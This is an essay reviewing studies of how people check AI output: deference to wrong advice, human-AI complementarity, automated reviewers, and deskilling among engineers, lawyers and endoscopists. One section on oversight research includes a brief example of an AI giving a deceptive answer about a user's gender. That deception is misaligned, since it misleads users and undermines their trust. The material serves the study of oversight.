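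A study of ear infections is slightly better at separating too much trust in AI from a lack of skill in checking it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students made diagnoses with a made-up AI that was right 86% of the time. Students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, and also the most likely to stick to a wrong diagnosis when it was right. People who simply trusted the AI too much would make the first mistake often and the second rarely, so making both suggests that these students and doctors were worse at telling good advice from bad. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3%.

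Experts who resist bad AI advice also turn down good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that dermatology professionals kept a right answer against misleading advice 85% of the time, compared with 67% for non-experts on a task about art. But when the professionals were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain these differences. Earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) also found that experts tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgement, while novices follow poor advice. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

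Some of the experts' advantage against wrong advice may come from a greater readiness to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the art task, the people who did best when the AI's advice was misleading tended to do worse on the items where the AI was right.

AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that this group's diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those was about 23 points lower. The trial included no untrained doctors, so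 it doesn't show how much worse they would have done.

### Knowing the answer and giving it up

Researchers need to know what a person would have answered alone to separate deference from a lack of skill. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked for that answer first in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their 46 dermatology physicians, most with at least four years' experience after residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and the medical sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

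The assistant raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, however, the doctor had the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%). This depended mostly on how the doctor judged the cited sources. Doctors who saw no support for the assistant's answer in the sources kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source supported it.

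These doctors first chose the right answer and then gave it up, which is about as close to pure deference as an experiment gets. But some of the right first answers must have been lucky guesses, and a doctor who was guessing had good reason to switch. The doctors also rated the sources themselves, so those who doubted their own answer may have read the sources more generously. Judging whether a source supports a claim is part of checking skill too, so a few of the 15 reversals may show a failure of skill rather than deference.

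How large the problem looks depends on which decisions are counted. The 17 right answers that doctors gave up for wrong advice were 35% of the cases where this could happen, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI advice harmed pathologists' answers in this way in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That figure is reassuring about the tool, but it is much weaker evidence about how readily pathologists follow wrong advice, because a share of all observations stays low whenever the AI is seldom wrong.

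People can also notice an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts who reviewed its judgements caught 44% of the planted errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. When they could change their own ratings, they revised 21% of those where the AI was wrong and only slightly fewer, 17%, where it was right.

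*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 online workers on what kind of person catches AI errors. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept or reject each figure. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they controlled which were wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude to AI predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity. A bonus for the best performers had no clear effect.

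The study gave everyone the same three screens of instructions, so its results cannot show whether scepticism matters more than training.

Comparing the kinds of error gives better evidence about skill. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a typo, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. The same people judged all of these figures, so deference to AI is unlikely to explain the difference. They probably didn't understand the rules well enough to apply them. However, each kind of error was tested on very few tables, and some tables were harder than others.

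Novices may be able to learn when to distrust an AI tool if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for a set answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the one that was always right (38%). Participants had little skill of their own to rely on, because the questions were hard: students in an earlier trial run got only 47% right with two options to choose from. Feedback may not be enough for professionals either, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports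 that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. At work, people often get no feedback on a confident error until something goes wrong.

### How AI help passes on the AI's errors

In most of these experiments, the AI gives a verdict and the person accepts or rejects it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help designed to leave more of the thinking to people. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. For each item, workers judged either whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it as unsafe, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a statement was true. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human one.

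Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. They tended to fail on different items. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and Sonnet was right where people were wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

In the first kind of help, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

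| Kind of help | Accuracy on all items | On items the model got right | On items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people improved on items the model could already do but got worse on those where it needed correcting. On detailed plans that were unsafe for a robot to carry out, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

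Of every 100 items that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone also got about 63 wrong, and people with Sonnet's help got 79 wrong. The additional 16 or so failures look like deference to Sonnet. The other 63 would probably have happened anyway, which suggests that people missed most of these errors through lack of skill.

In one case, an AI told a user they were statistically less likely to develop an eating disorder, which only made sense if the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it claimed to have no information. All three people working alone called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's list of possible readings included that one, but two of the three people who saw the list chose "not deceptive". In another case, all three people with Sonnet's help gave the wrong answer, with less confidence than the unaided group had in the right one. Shi and colleagues comment that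 "they doubted and deferred anyway".

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited people for each condition in separate rounds and can't show that assignment was random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also found and corrected two faults in their data that had each distorted the comparison between conditions. The models that advised people couldn't search the web, but the versions that supplied the benchmark answers could on two of the factual datasets, so people sometimes saw worse advice than the table implies. The raters were crowd workers. Specialists might resist wrong advice better, though the dermatologists' experience with citations suggests they might not.

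If the pattern holds, Gan and Gan's method of combining evidence overstates how well oversight works. It treats the person and the checker as independent, but a person who has already seen the AI's answer partly repeats it in their own judgement.

### Whether automated checkers can replace expert reviewers

Employers might respond to these findings by using software instead of people to check AI output. Experts are expensive, miss many errors and can be swayed by a well-chosen citation, while software can read everything it is given without getting tired. Software already performs well on some tasks. Shi and colleagues rejected several datasets because a model scored too high on them, including one on finding hidden backdoors in programs, where it scored 95.8%. Their final collection contains only tasks on which the screening model scored below 70%, so it understates what automated checkers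 can do in general.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how well AI systems catch errors in scientific papers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting statements, then gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak mentions a similar study by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, in which the best set-up found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

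The figure of 71 probably understates what the technology can do. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy for the models that he had to write harder ones, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. He also didn't have human reviewers check the same papers, so a single expert might have done worse than 71. In Ma and colleagues' reviewing tasks, six out of 20 people missed even the most visible defect.

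But Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven per paper matched a planted error. The rest might identify real flaws in the original papers, or they might be wrong. Pooling comments from several runs makes them much harder to sort. The 11 runs in Litvak's ranking produced 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, though many must be duplicates. Someone with checking skill has to decide which are right, because if another model decides, its own errors go unchecked.

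All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion, which readers rely on to judge whether the researchers picked out favourable results. He argues that a careful reviewer would ask about them. That seems likely for a good reviewer who knows what papers in the field should contain, but it is still a guess, because people also find omissions hard to spot. None of Ma and colleagues' participants noticed the missing result in the notebook, and the experts in *EduPanel* caught 40% of the AI's omissions, compared with 51% of the cases where it reported something that wasn't there.

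The seven omissions also show the limits of adding more checkers. All 11 systems missed the same seven in 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. Some overlap is expected, because some of the 11 were the same model with different settings and some errors are harder for everyone. Still, an organisation that runs several AI checkers has less protection than their separate scores suggest.

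People could add something here if they make different errors from the models. Shi and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 0 when the two sides' errors are unrelated and 1 when both fail on exactly the same items. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either side had it would have been right on 74.9% of the items with the two models, and on 78.1% to 79.1% with people and a model. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were less accurate overall.

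This is the best evidence that a second AI is a poor substitute for a person, and the people involved had no special training. But the advantage is only three or four percentage points, and it depends on a referee who is never wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets and confidence measures to decide when to use the human answer. Even with the best rule for each, they did 0.3 points worse on average than by always using the more accurate side. Several of the rules rely on how consistently the model answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer five times in a row, these rules give no reason to bring in a person, so the errors that most need a human reviewer may never reach one. The two models are also well behind today's best, and nobody has repeated the comparison with stronger models or expert reviewers.

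In the study by Ma and colleagues, having AI agents check their own work did not help two novices catch leakage, the error this field cares about most. One novice had agents criticise each other, and the other asked them whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both handed in complete notebooks without learning of the leakage. The researchers also used an OpenAI model to help mark the notebooks and had to correct 15 of its 160 scores. Most of the corrections were on the leakage item, where the model sometimes missed the error.

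### What tests and proofs can settle

Some automatic checks don't depend on anyone's judgement, human or artificial. A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated, and no mathematician has to follow the argument. A step that doesn't follow fails however confident or fluent the AI was, so an organisation loses little oversight if it can no longer check such steps by hand.

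Someone still has to decide what to test or prove. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a hospital's patient records, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every record would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same records as the input. Most programmers would spot that gap, but only someone who knows the medicine is likely to spot one in the rules for adjusting a drug dose to a patient's kidney function. Tests written by the same AI offer little protection, because they can repeat its misunderstanding.

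Label leakage is an error of this kind. Ordinary tests would have passed, because the code ran and the model predicted its label. To find the fault, someone had to ask what the label was supposed to measure. Once an expert has recognised the problem, a programmer can write a check that traces which columns went into the label and looks for them among the model's inputs. Each error that experts understand can become a test in this way, so their work gradually shrinks to errors nobody has seen before.

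Many judgements have no specification to test against. Whether a message is deceptive depends on how the reader will interpret it. A biopsy can show what a shadow on a scan is, but someone must first decide that the shadow needs one.

Where good tests exist, far fewer experts may be enough, because reading a page of requirements takes much less time than reading the program that meets them. Those experts would spend most of their time looking for missing requirements, the kind of error that Litvak's systems and Ma and colleagues' participants were worst at finding.

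## Experiments on learning and keeping skills while working with AI

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor way to find out whether AI use stops people from learning to spot errors or weakens the skill in those who have it, because the groups may already differ. Keen beginners may take up a new tool first, and struggling ones may rely on it most. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who can use AI, letting everyone work or study, and then testing both groups without AI. In a large enough trial, the groups start out much alike, so AI is the likely cause of any later difference.

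Fan found that controlled studies mostly recruit students and novices, so most of these trials test for failure to learn rather than skill loss.

### Software engineers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn a programming library that was new to them. The library was for asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website. A common mistake in such code is to call an operation without telling the program to wait for it. The line looks normal, but the operation may never run. Only some of the engineers could use an AI assistant while they coded. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

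The engineers with access to the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, though people who handed over all the coding were somewhat faster.

Engineers who had worked with AI scored 17 percentage points lower than those who had worked without it, which means about a quarter fewer right answers. The gap is often misreported as a 17% reduction. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives it as 0.738 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.010. If one engineer were picked at random from each group, the one who had worked without AI would score higher about 70% of the time. If the two groups were the same size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

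The large gap on error-finding is probably because people who write unfamiliar code by hand keep breaking it and have to work out what went wrong each time. An assistant that supplies working code, or repairs the broken code for them, takes away that practice.

Scores also varied a lot among the engineers who had the assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, three groups had average scores of 24% to 39%: those who pasted in the assistant's code, those who started alone but handed the task over when it got hard, and those who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix errors. Engineers who asked for explanations did much better.

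The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so their results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Suppose the assistant lowers everyone's score by 17 points, however they use it. Strong engineers who would have scored 82% alone score 65%, and weaker ones who would have scored 52% score 35%. If the strong ones tend to ask for explanations and the weaker ones tend to paste code, asking for explanations will seem to raise scores by 30 points even though it has no effect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same problem. It reports that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but the people who asked were probably those who found the puzzles hard.

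The average effect on the engineers doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided who got the assistant. It is good evidence that people learn less from a short session when AI does some of the work, but weaker evidence about a career, since an engineer who uses the library for a year will have many more chances to understand it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* points out that the quiz came immediately after the task and that the assistant only answered requests in a sidebar. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a bigger effect. The Next Web also notes that Anthropic ran the study and sells the assistant, so publishing the result was either unusually candid or a way to promote products designed for learning.

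### Three months of patent drafting

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. A patent application describes an invention and makes claims that define what the patent will protect, so one careless word can narrow that protection. Calling a part "essential", for example, may limit the patent to versions of the invention that have that part. Patent lawyers call such words "patent profanity", and part of their job is to find them in each other's drafts.

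According to a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, the researchers gave 90 of the 133 lawyers an AI drafting assistant and left the other 43 with their usual legal tools. The assistant could rewrite a passage, insert new text, comment on a draft from an editor's or an expert's point of view, and look for inconsistencies. About two weeks into the trial, and again after about three months, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for a made-up invention, and the AI group used the assistant both times.

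At the end, both groups of lawyers had to correct an AI-written draft without using AI. The draft contained many errors of substance and style, and the lawyers also had to comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Attorneys at a separate firm graded all the work without knowing who had used AI. This task is much closer to oversight than a quiz is, because the lawyers were reviewing faulty AI output after months of working with or without AI.

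With the assistant, the AI group's drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's in the first round and 0.38 higher in the second. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained the most. On the final task, done without AI, the AI group was still ahead by 0.32 standard deviations, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Seniors were ahead by 0.45, which would lift an average lawyer above about two-thirds of the control group. Juniors showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that they had more strong results and more weak ones. Autor summarised the findings by calling AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

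The seniors' result counts against rapid skill loss. They already had the skill, and after using AI for three months they did better without it than colleagues who hadn't used it in that time. One possible reason is that using the assistant involved a lot of checking, because a lawyer has to read an AI's draft critically before sending it to a client. The assistant's comments may also have taught them something. The trial doesn't separate these explanations.

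The juniors' result is much less certain than the headlines suggest. Only 91 lawyers completed the final task, and 24 were juniors (17 with AI and seven without). If juniors' scores vary about as much as everyone else's, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so a result of no average difference is compatible with a large loss or a large gain. The margin on the gap between seniors and juniors is about one standard deviation, so the trial can't reliably show that seniors learned more. Even the seniors' gain has a margin of about 0.5 standard deviations. These rough margins are based only on group sizes, and a statistical model that accounts for other differences between the lawyers could narrow them.

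The split in juniors' scores rests on a comparison with seven people, so one or two unusual lawyers among them would change the result. A wider spread also doesn't mean that some juniors got worse. Under the registered plan in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), participants would correct sample drafts in both rounds, but Park lists this task only at the end. Without a score from the start, nobody can tell whether a junior with a low score had declined or had always been weak at reviewing.

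The plan mentions different levels of expertise, but its public list of main outcomes doesn't include the comparison between juniors and seniors or the spread of scores. It allowed for up to 350 lawyers. A trial would need about 175 juniors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups.

The study has some smaller limitations. About a third of each group didn't complete the final task. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Google conducted and paid for the study, and Autor's six co-authors work there. The graders rated the corrected drafts on a five-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, which gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. A lawyer who found a few serious errors and one who fixed many small ones could therefore have got the same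 score.

### What separates gains from losses

We can infer little about experienced professionals from trials with students, but these trials help to explain why AI use sometimes improves learning and sometimes harms it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students AI help with mathematics, and Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several trials in which people worked with AI and then without it. Barcaui (2025) gave people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Fan brings these results together.

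| Trial | People in the trial | Help available | Later result without AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | About 1,000 | Answers on request | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, restricted chatbot | Same trial | Hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | Solutions or hints, as the person asked | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
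| Barcaui | 120 | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Any AI tool the student chose | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

Bastani and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they randomly assigned the kind of help as well as access to it. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the one that gave hints did 127% better in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have seemed successful.

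How the tool gave help therefore mattered, at least for these students. The restricted chatbot caused no detectable loss, but hints could still do harm. It also produced no detectable exam gain, even though practice scores more than doubled, so much of what students could do with hints must have depended on having them.

Contractor and Reyes found that one study session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and that access to AI increased this gain by about a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with AI didn't rate their own knowledge any higher than students without it did, so the gain didn't come with the inflated confidence people often associate with AI use.

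Some of the gain may have come from cheating, because students who'd had AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded rule-breakers, the effect was between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on whether they identified them from the proctors, the students' own reports or agreement between the two. Excluding people after random assignment can itself introduce bias, because it removes more students from one group than the other. Still, the estimate stayed positive, which is evidence against the idea that AI always harms learning.

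The average results of these trials differ, but in each one the effect varied with how people used AI. Liu and colleagues found the harm mainly among people who asked for solutions. In Contractor and Reyes, the gains were mostly among students who had the AI explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had the tool. The software engineers showed much the same pattern. Researchers usually interpret this to mean that people learn when they work on the problem themselves and use AI to get past an obstacle, and learn little when AI produces the answer.

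I'd expect that to be broadly right,

 but none of the trials in Fan's review tested it directly. Researchers assigned what a tool would offer and could not assign what people did with it. A student can click through a series of hints until the answer appears, and another can study a full solution line by line.

Some results also don't fit the idea that more effort means more learning. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which Fan describes, the odds of revising their work were about three times as high for students who got direct advice from an AI as for students who got only prompts to reflect. Many novices didn't know what to do with the prompts. The trial measured revision, not later skill, but learners who can't act on a prompt are unlikely to learn much from it.

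*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), which reports a trial at the University of Minnesota, fits the rule less well. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group of law students could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset, and the other could use it only as a final editor. The first group had its help summarising unfamiliar legal sources, and then did better than the second at applying the law when neither group had AI. The AI had done part of the first group's thinking, yet those students seem to have learned more. Perhaps a clear summary gave them a better start than one they would have written alone.

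When everyone then used AI to revise their work, weak memos got better and strong ones got worse. Good students may have deferred to the AI and accepted changes they should have rejected. The result could also be regression to the mean, since some of the strongest memos owed their scores partly to luck and would probably have scored lower on a second marking anyway. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) adds that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

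These results better fit a narrower version of the rule, that people learn the part of a task they practise and can apply it on a test that requires the same kind of thinking. The law students still had to apply the law themselves, so help with the summary did them little harm. To oversee AI, people most need to practise looking for errors before anyone has pointed them out. They may still get that practice when an AI writes only the first draft, but probably not when it also reviews the draft.

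AI can also act as a teacher while the learner does the whole task. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. According to Fan, the participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a far larger effect than any in the table. Empathic communication is very different from finding faults in code or contracts, but the arrangement would be easy to copy. A trainee would mark up a faulty document before seeing what the AI found.

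Trainees may not keep to such an arrangement if they can get the answer whenever they like. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* compares AI tutoring that only gives tips at key moments with AI tutoring that also helps on request. The extra help can reduce practice and long-term progress, even when learners know it harms them. An employer shouldn't expect much from an AI tool's learning mode if staff can switch it off under deadline pressure.

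### How a more accurate assistant could teach less

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) models how people learn to judge claims through practice. Suppose an AI assistant assesses the claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. The assistant correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. A person who copies this answer is right but gets no practice. Trattner calls comparing the people in the trial with the people in the claim a check. In the model, a check adds to the person's skill even if they reach the wrong conclusion, as long as they then get a correct explanation. Reading the explanation without checking first adds much less.

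Whether people check depends on how reliable they think the assistant is. Trattner represents this belief as

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

where ρ₀ is the reliability people were told to expect, n is the number of answers they have seen, m is how many of those were right, and κ is the number of answers the original statement is worth to them. Suppose a user hears that an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives this as much weight as 20 answers. After 80 answers, all of them right, perceived reliability is (18 + 80) / 100, or 98%. The user now has less reason to check and so learns less from each case.

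When AI answers are nearly always right, users sensibly stop checking them, and so lose practice without anyone deciding that they should. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, an employer with a better checker deliberately pays for less practice.

The model also implies that a trainer could help by asking which change to the sports-drink trial would make the evidence sufficient. The assistant's verdict doesn't contain the answer, so the trainee has to think about who took part. If the task forces this kind of check, the assistant's accuracy should make no difference to learning. Trattner has so far tested the model only in simulations, and it assumes that a correct explanation follows every case. Professionals who review AI output rarely get one. The assumption about explanations may also be wrong for novices, who often learn well from worked examples.

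Asking people to record their own judgement before they see an AI's answer can make them defer to it less, but it may not replace training. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they answered first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether their answers were right.

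### From short tests to months of reviewing

Someone answering a quiz question about a faulty piece of code knows that something is wrong and where to look. A reviewer at work may have to read hundreds of lines, most of them correct, without knowing whether there is an error. An engineer could therefore do well on the quiz and still miss the same fault in a long file. The patent lawyers had a more realistic document, but it was full of errors, so they had good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who has seen a month of sound drafts may read the next one less carefully.

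Most of the student and software trials also end within hours or days, too soon to measure what people later forget or learn. Barcaui's 45-day test suggests that a disadvantage can last, though it measured what people remembered from studying, not how well they reviewed anything. Trattner mentions a study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which talking to an AI improved people's judgements of new claims at the time, but their accuracy without it fell over four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder claims later on could have caused the decline.

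Professionals who work with AI may learn nothing extra from it as often as they lose skills. In a trial by Wiles and colleagues (2026), also in Trattner's review, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. Afterwards, without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. An employer who saw the assisted work might easily have concluded that the consultants had learned data science, and assigned them to check later analyses.

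Skill loss is harder to study in a trial, because it may take years and requires experienced people to give up much of their practice. The senior patent lawyers kept drafting and reviewing with a tool that left them many of the decisions, so we can infer little from their gain about a lawyer who only approves an agent's finished applications. Their gain also doesn't provide the rate of decline used in Gan and Gan's model, because that rate applies to skill people have stopped using.

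In medicine, the best-known evidence of skill loss is still the contested observational study of colonoscopy. Scientific American cites it as showing how quickly AI can erode doctors' abilities.

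## Doctors, programmers and call-centre staff observed after AI arrived

Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from observing workplaces, where people use AI for months on work that matters. But other things also change over those months, so it is often hard to tell what caused a decline. Both points apply to the colonoscopy study.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so clinics use the rate as a measure of quality.

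Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics were in a randomised trial, so the tool was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the tool came into use. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

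| Procedures without AI | Before (795) | After (648) | 95% range for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 1.6 to 10.5 points |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The range for the main result follows from the counts. The standard error of the difference is

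√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either side of a fall of 6.0 points gives 1.6 to 10.5. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but its size is very uncertain.

The formula also treats the procedures as independent, although the same 19 doctors did all of them. The researchers' regression gave each doctor a separate starting rate but assumed the same change for all of them, and the changes appear to have differed widely. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women, from 37.5% to 22.4%, and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, which could easily be chance. The combined rate fell from 34.6% to 24.6% at the two clinics with the highest starting rates, and from 22.3% to 19.7% at the other two. Because so much of the fall came from a few doctors and clinics, the true margin of error is probably wider than the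 calculated one.

Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason for the large falls at the two better clinics. It could explain why the falls were largest there, but it could explain the overall fall only if the four clinics together had an unusually good three months before AI arrived.

### Different doctors or different patients

The adenoma detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as how often doctors find them, because its denominator includes patients who have no adenoma to find. It is roughly the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. Suppose 40% of patients had adenomas before AI arrived and doctors found them in 71% of these patients, for a detection rate of 28.4%. The rate would fall to 22.4% if doctors now found adenomas in only 56% of the patients who had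 them, or if doctors were as good as ever but only 31.5% of patients had adenomas.

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59 after AI arrived, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so the first change would lower the detection rate and the second would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived with the adjustment, and 30% lower without it. Age alone is also too weak an explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to produce the whole decline.

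But a regression can adjust only for what the clinics recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients before AI was introduced and 40% after. On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. If the people who had been waiting were less urgent cases, fewer of them may have had adenomas. The researchers list the suspension as a possible confounder, and it is probably the most serious one. A staggered introduction of AI would have helped, but all four clinics started within three weeks.

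The results from days with AI don't settle whether the doctors lost skill. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, a higher rate than on days without AI but lower than the 28.4% before they had the tool. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have searched less carefully on all days and the tool made up part of the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such tools, because the doctors in the comparison groups had also got used to AI. That follows if the skill loss is real, but it is not further evidence of the loss.

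Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also thinks that unrecorded differences between patients probably remain. She points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether the trial had randomised all the later patients, and that it gives no withdrawal times. The withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, and doctors who hurry find less. If doctors sped up after AI arrived, the remedy would be to slow down rather than retrain. Zhou adds that the overall detection rate was 25.7%, below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

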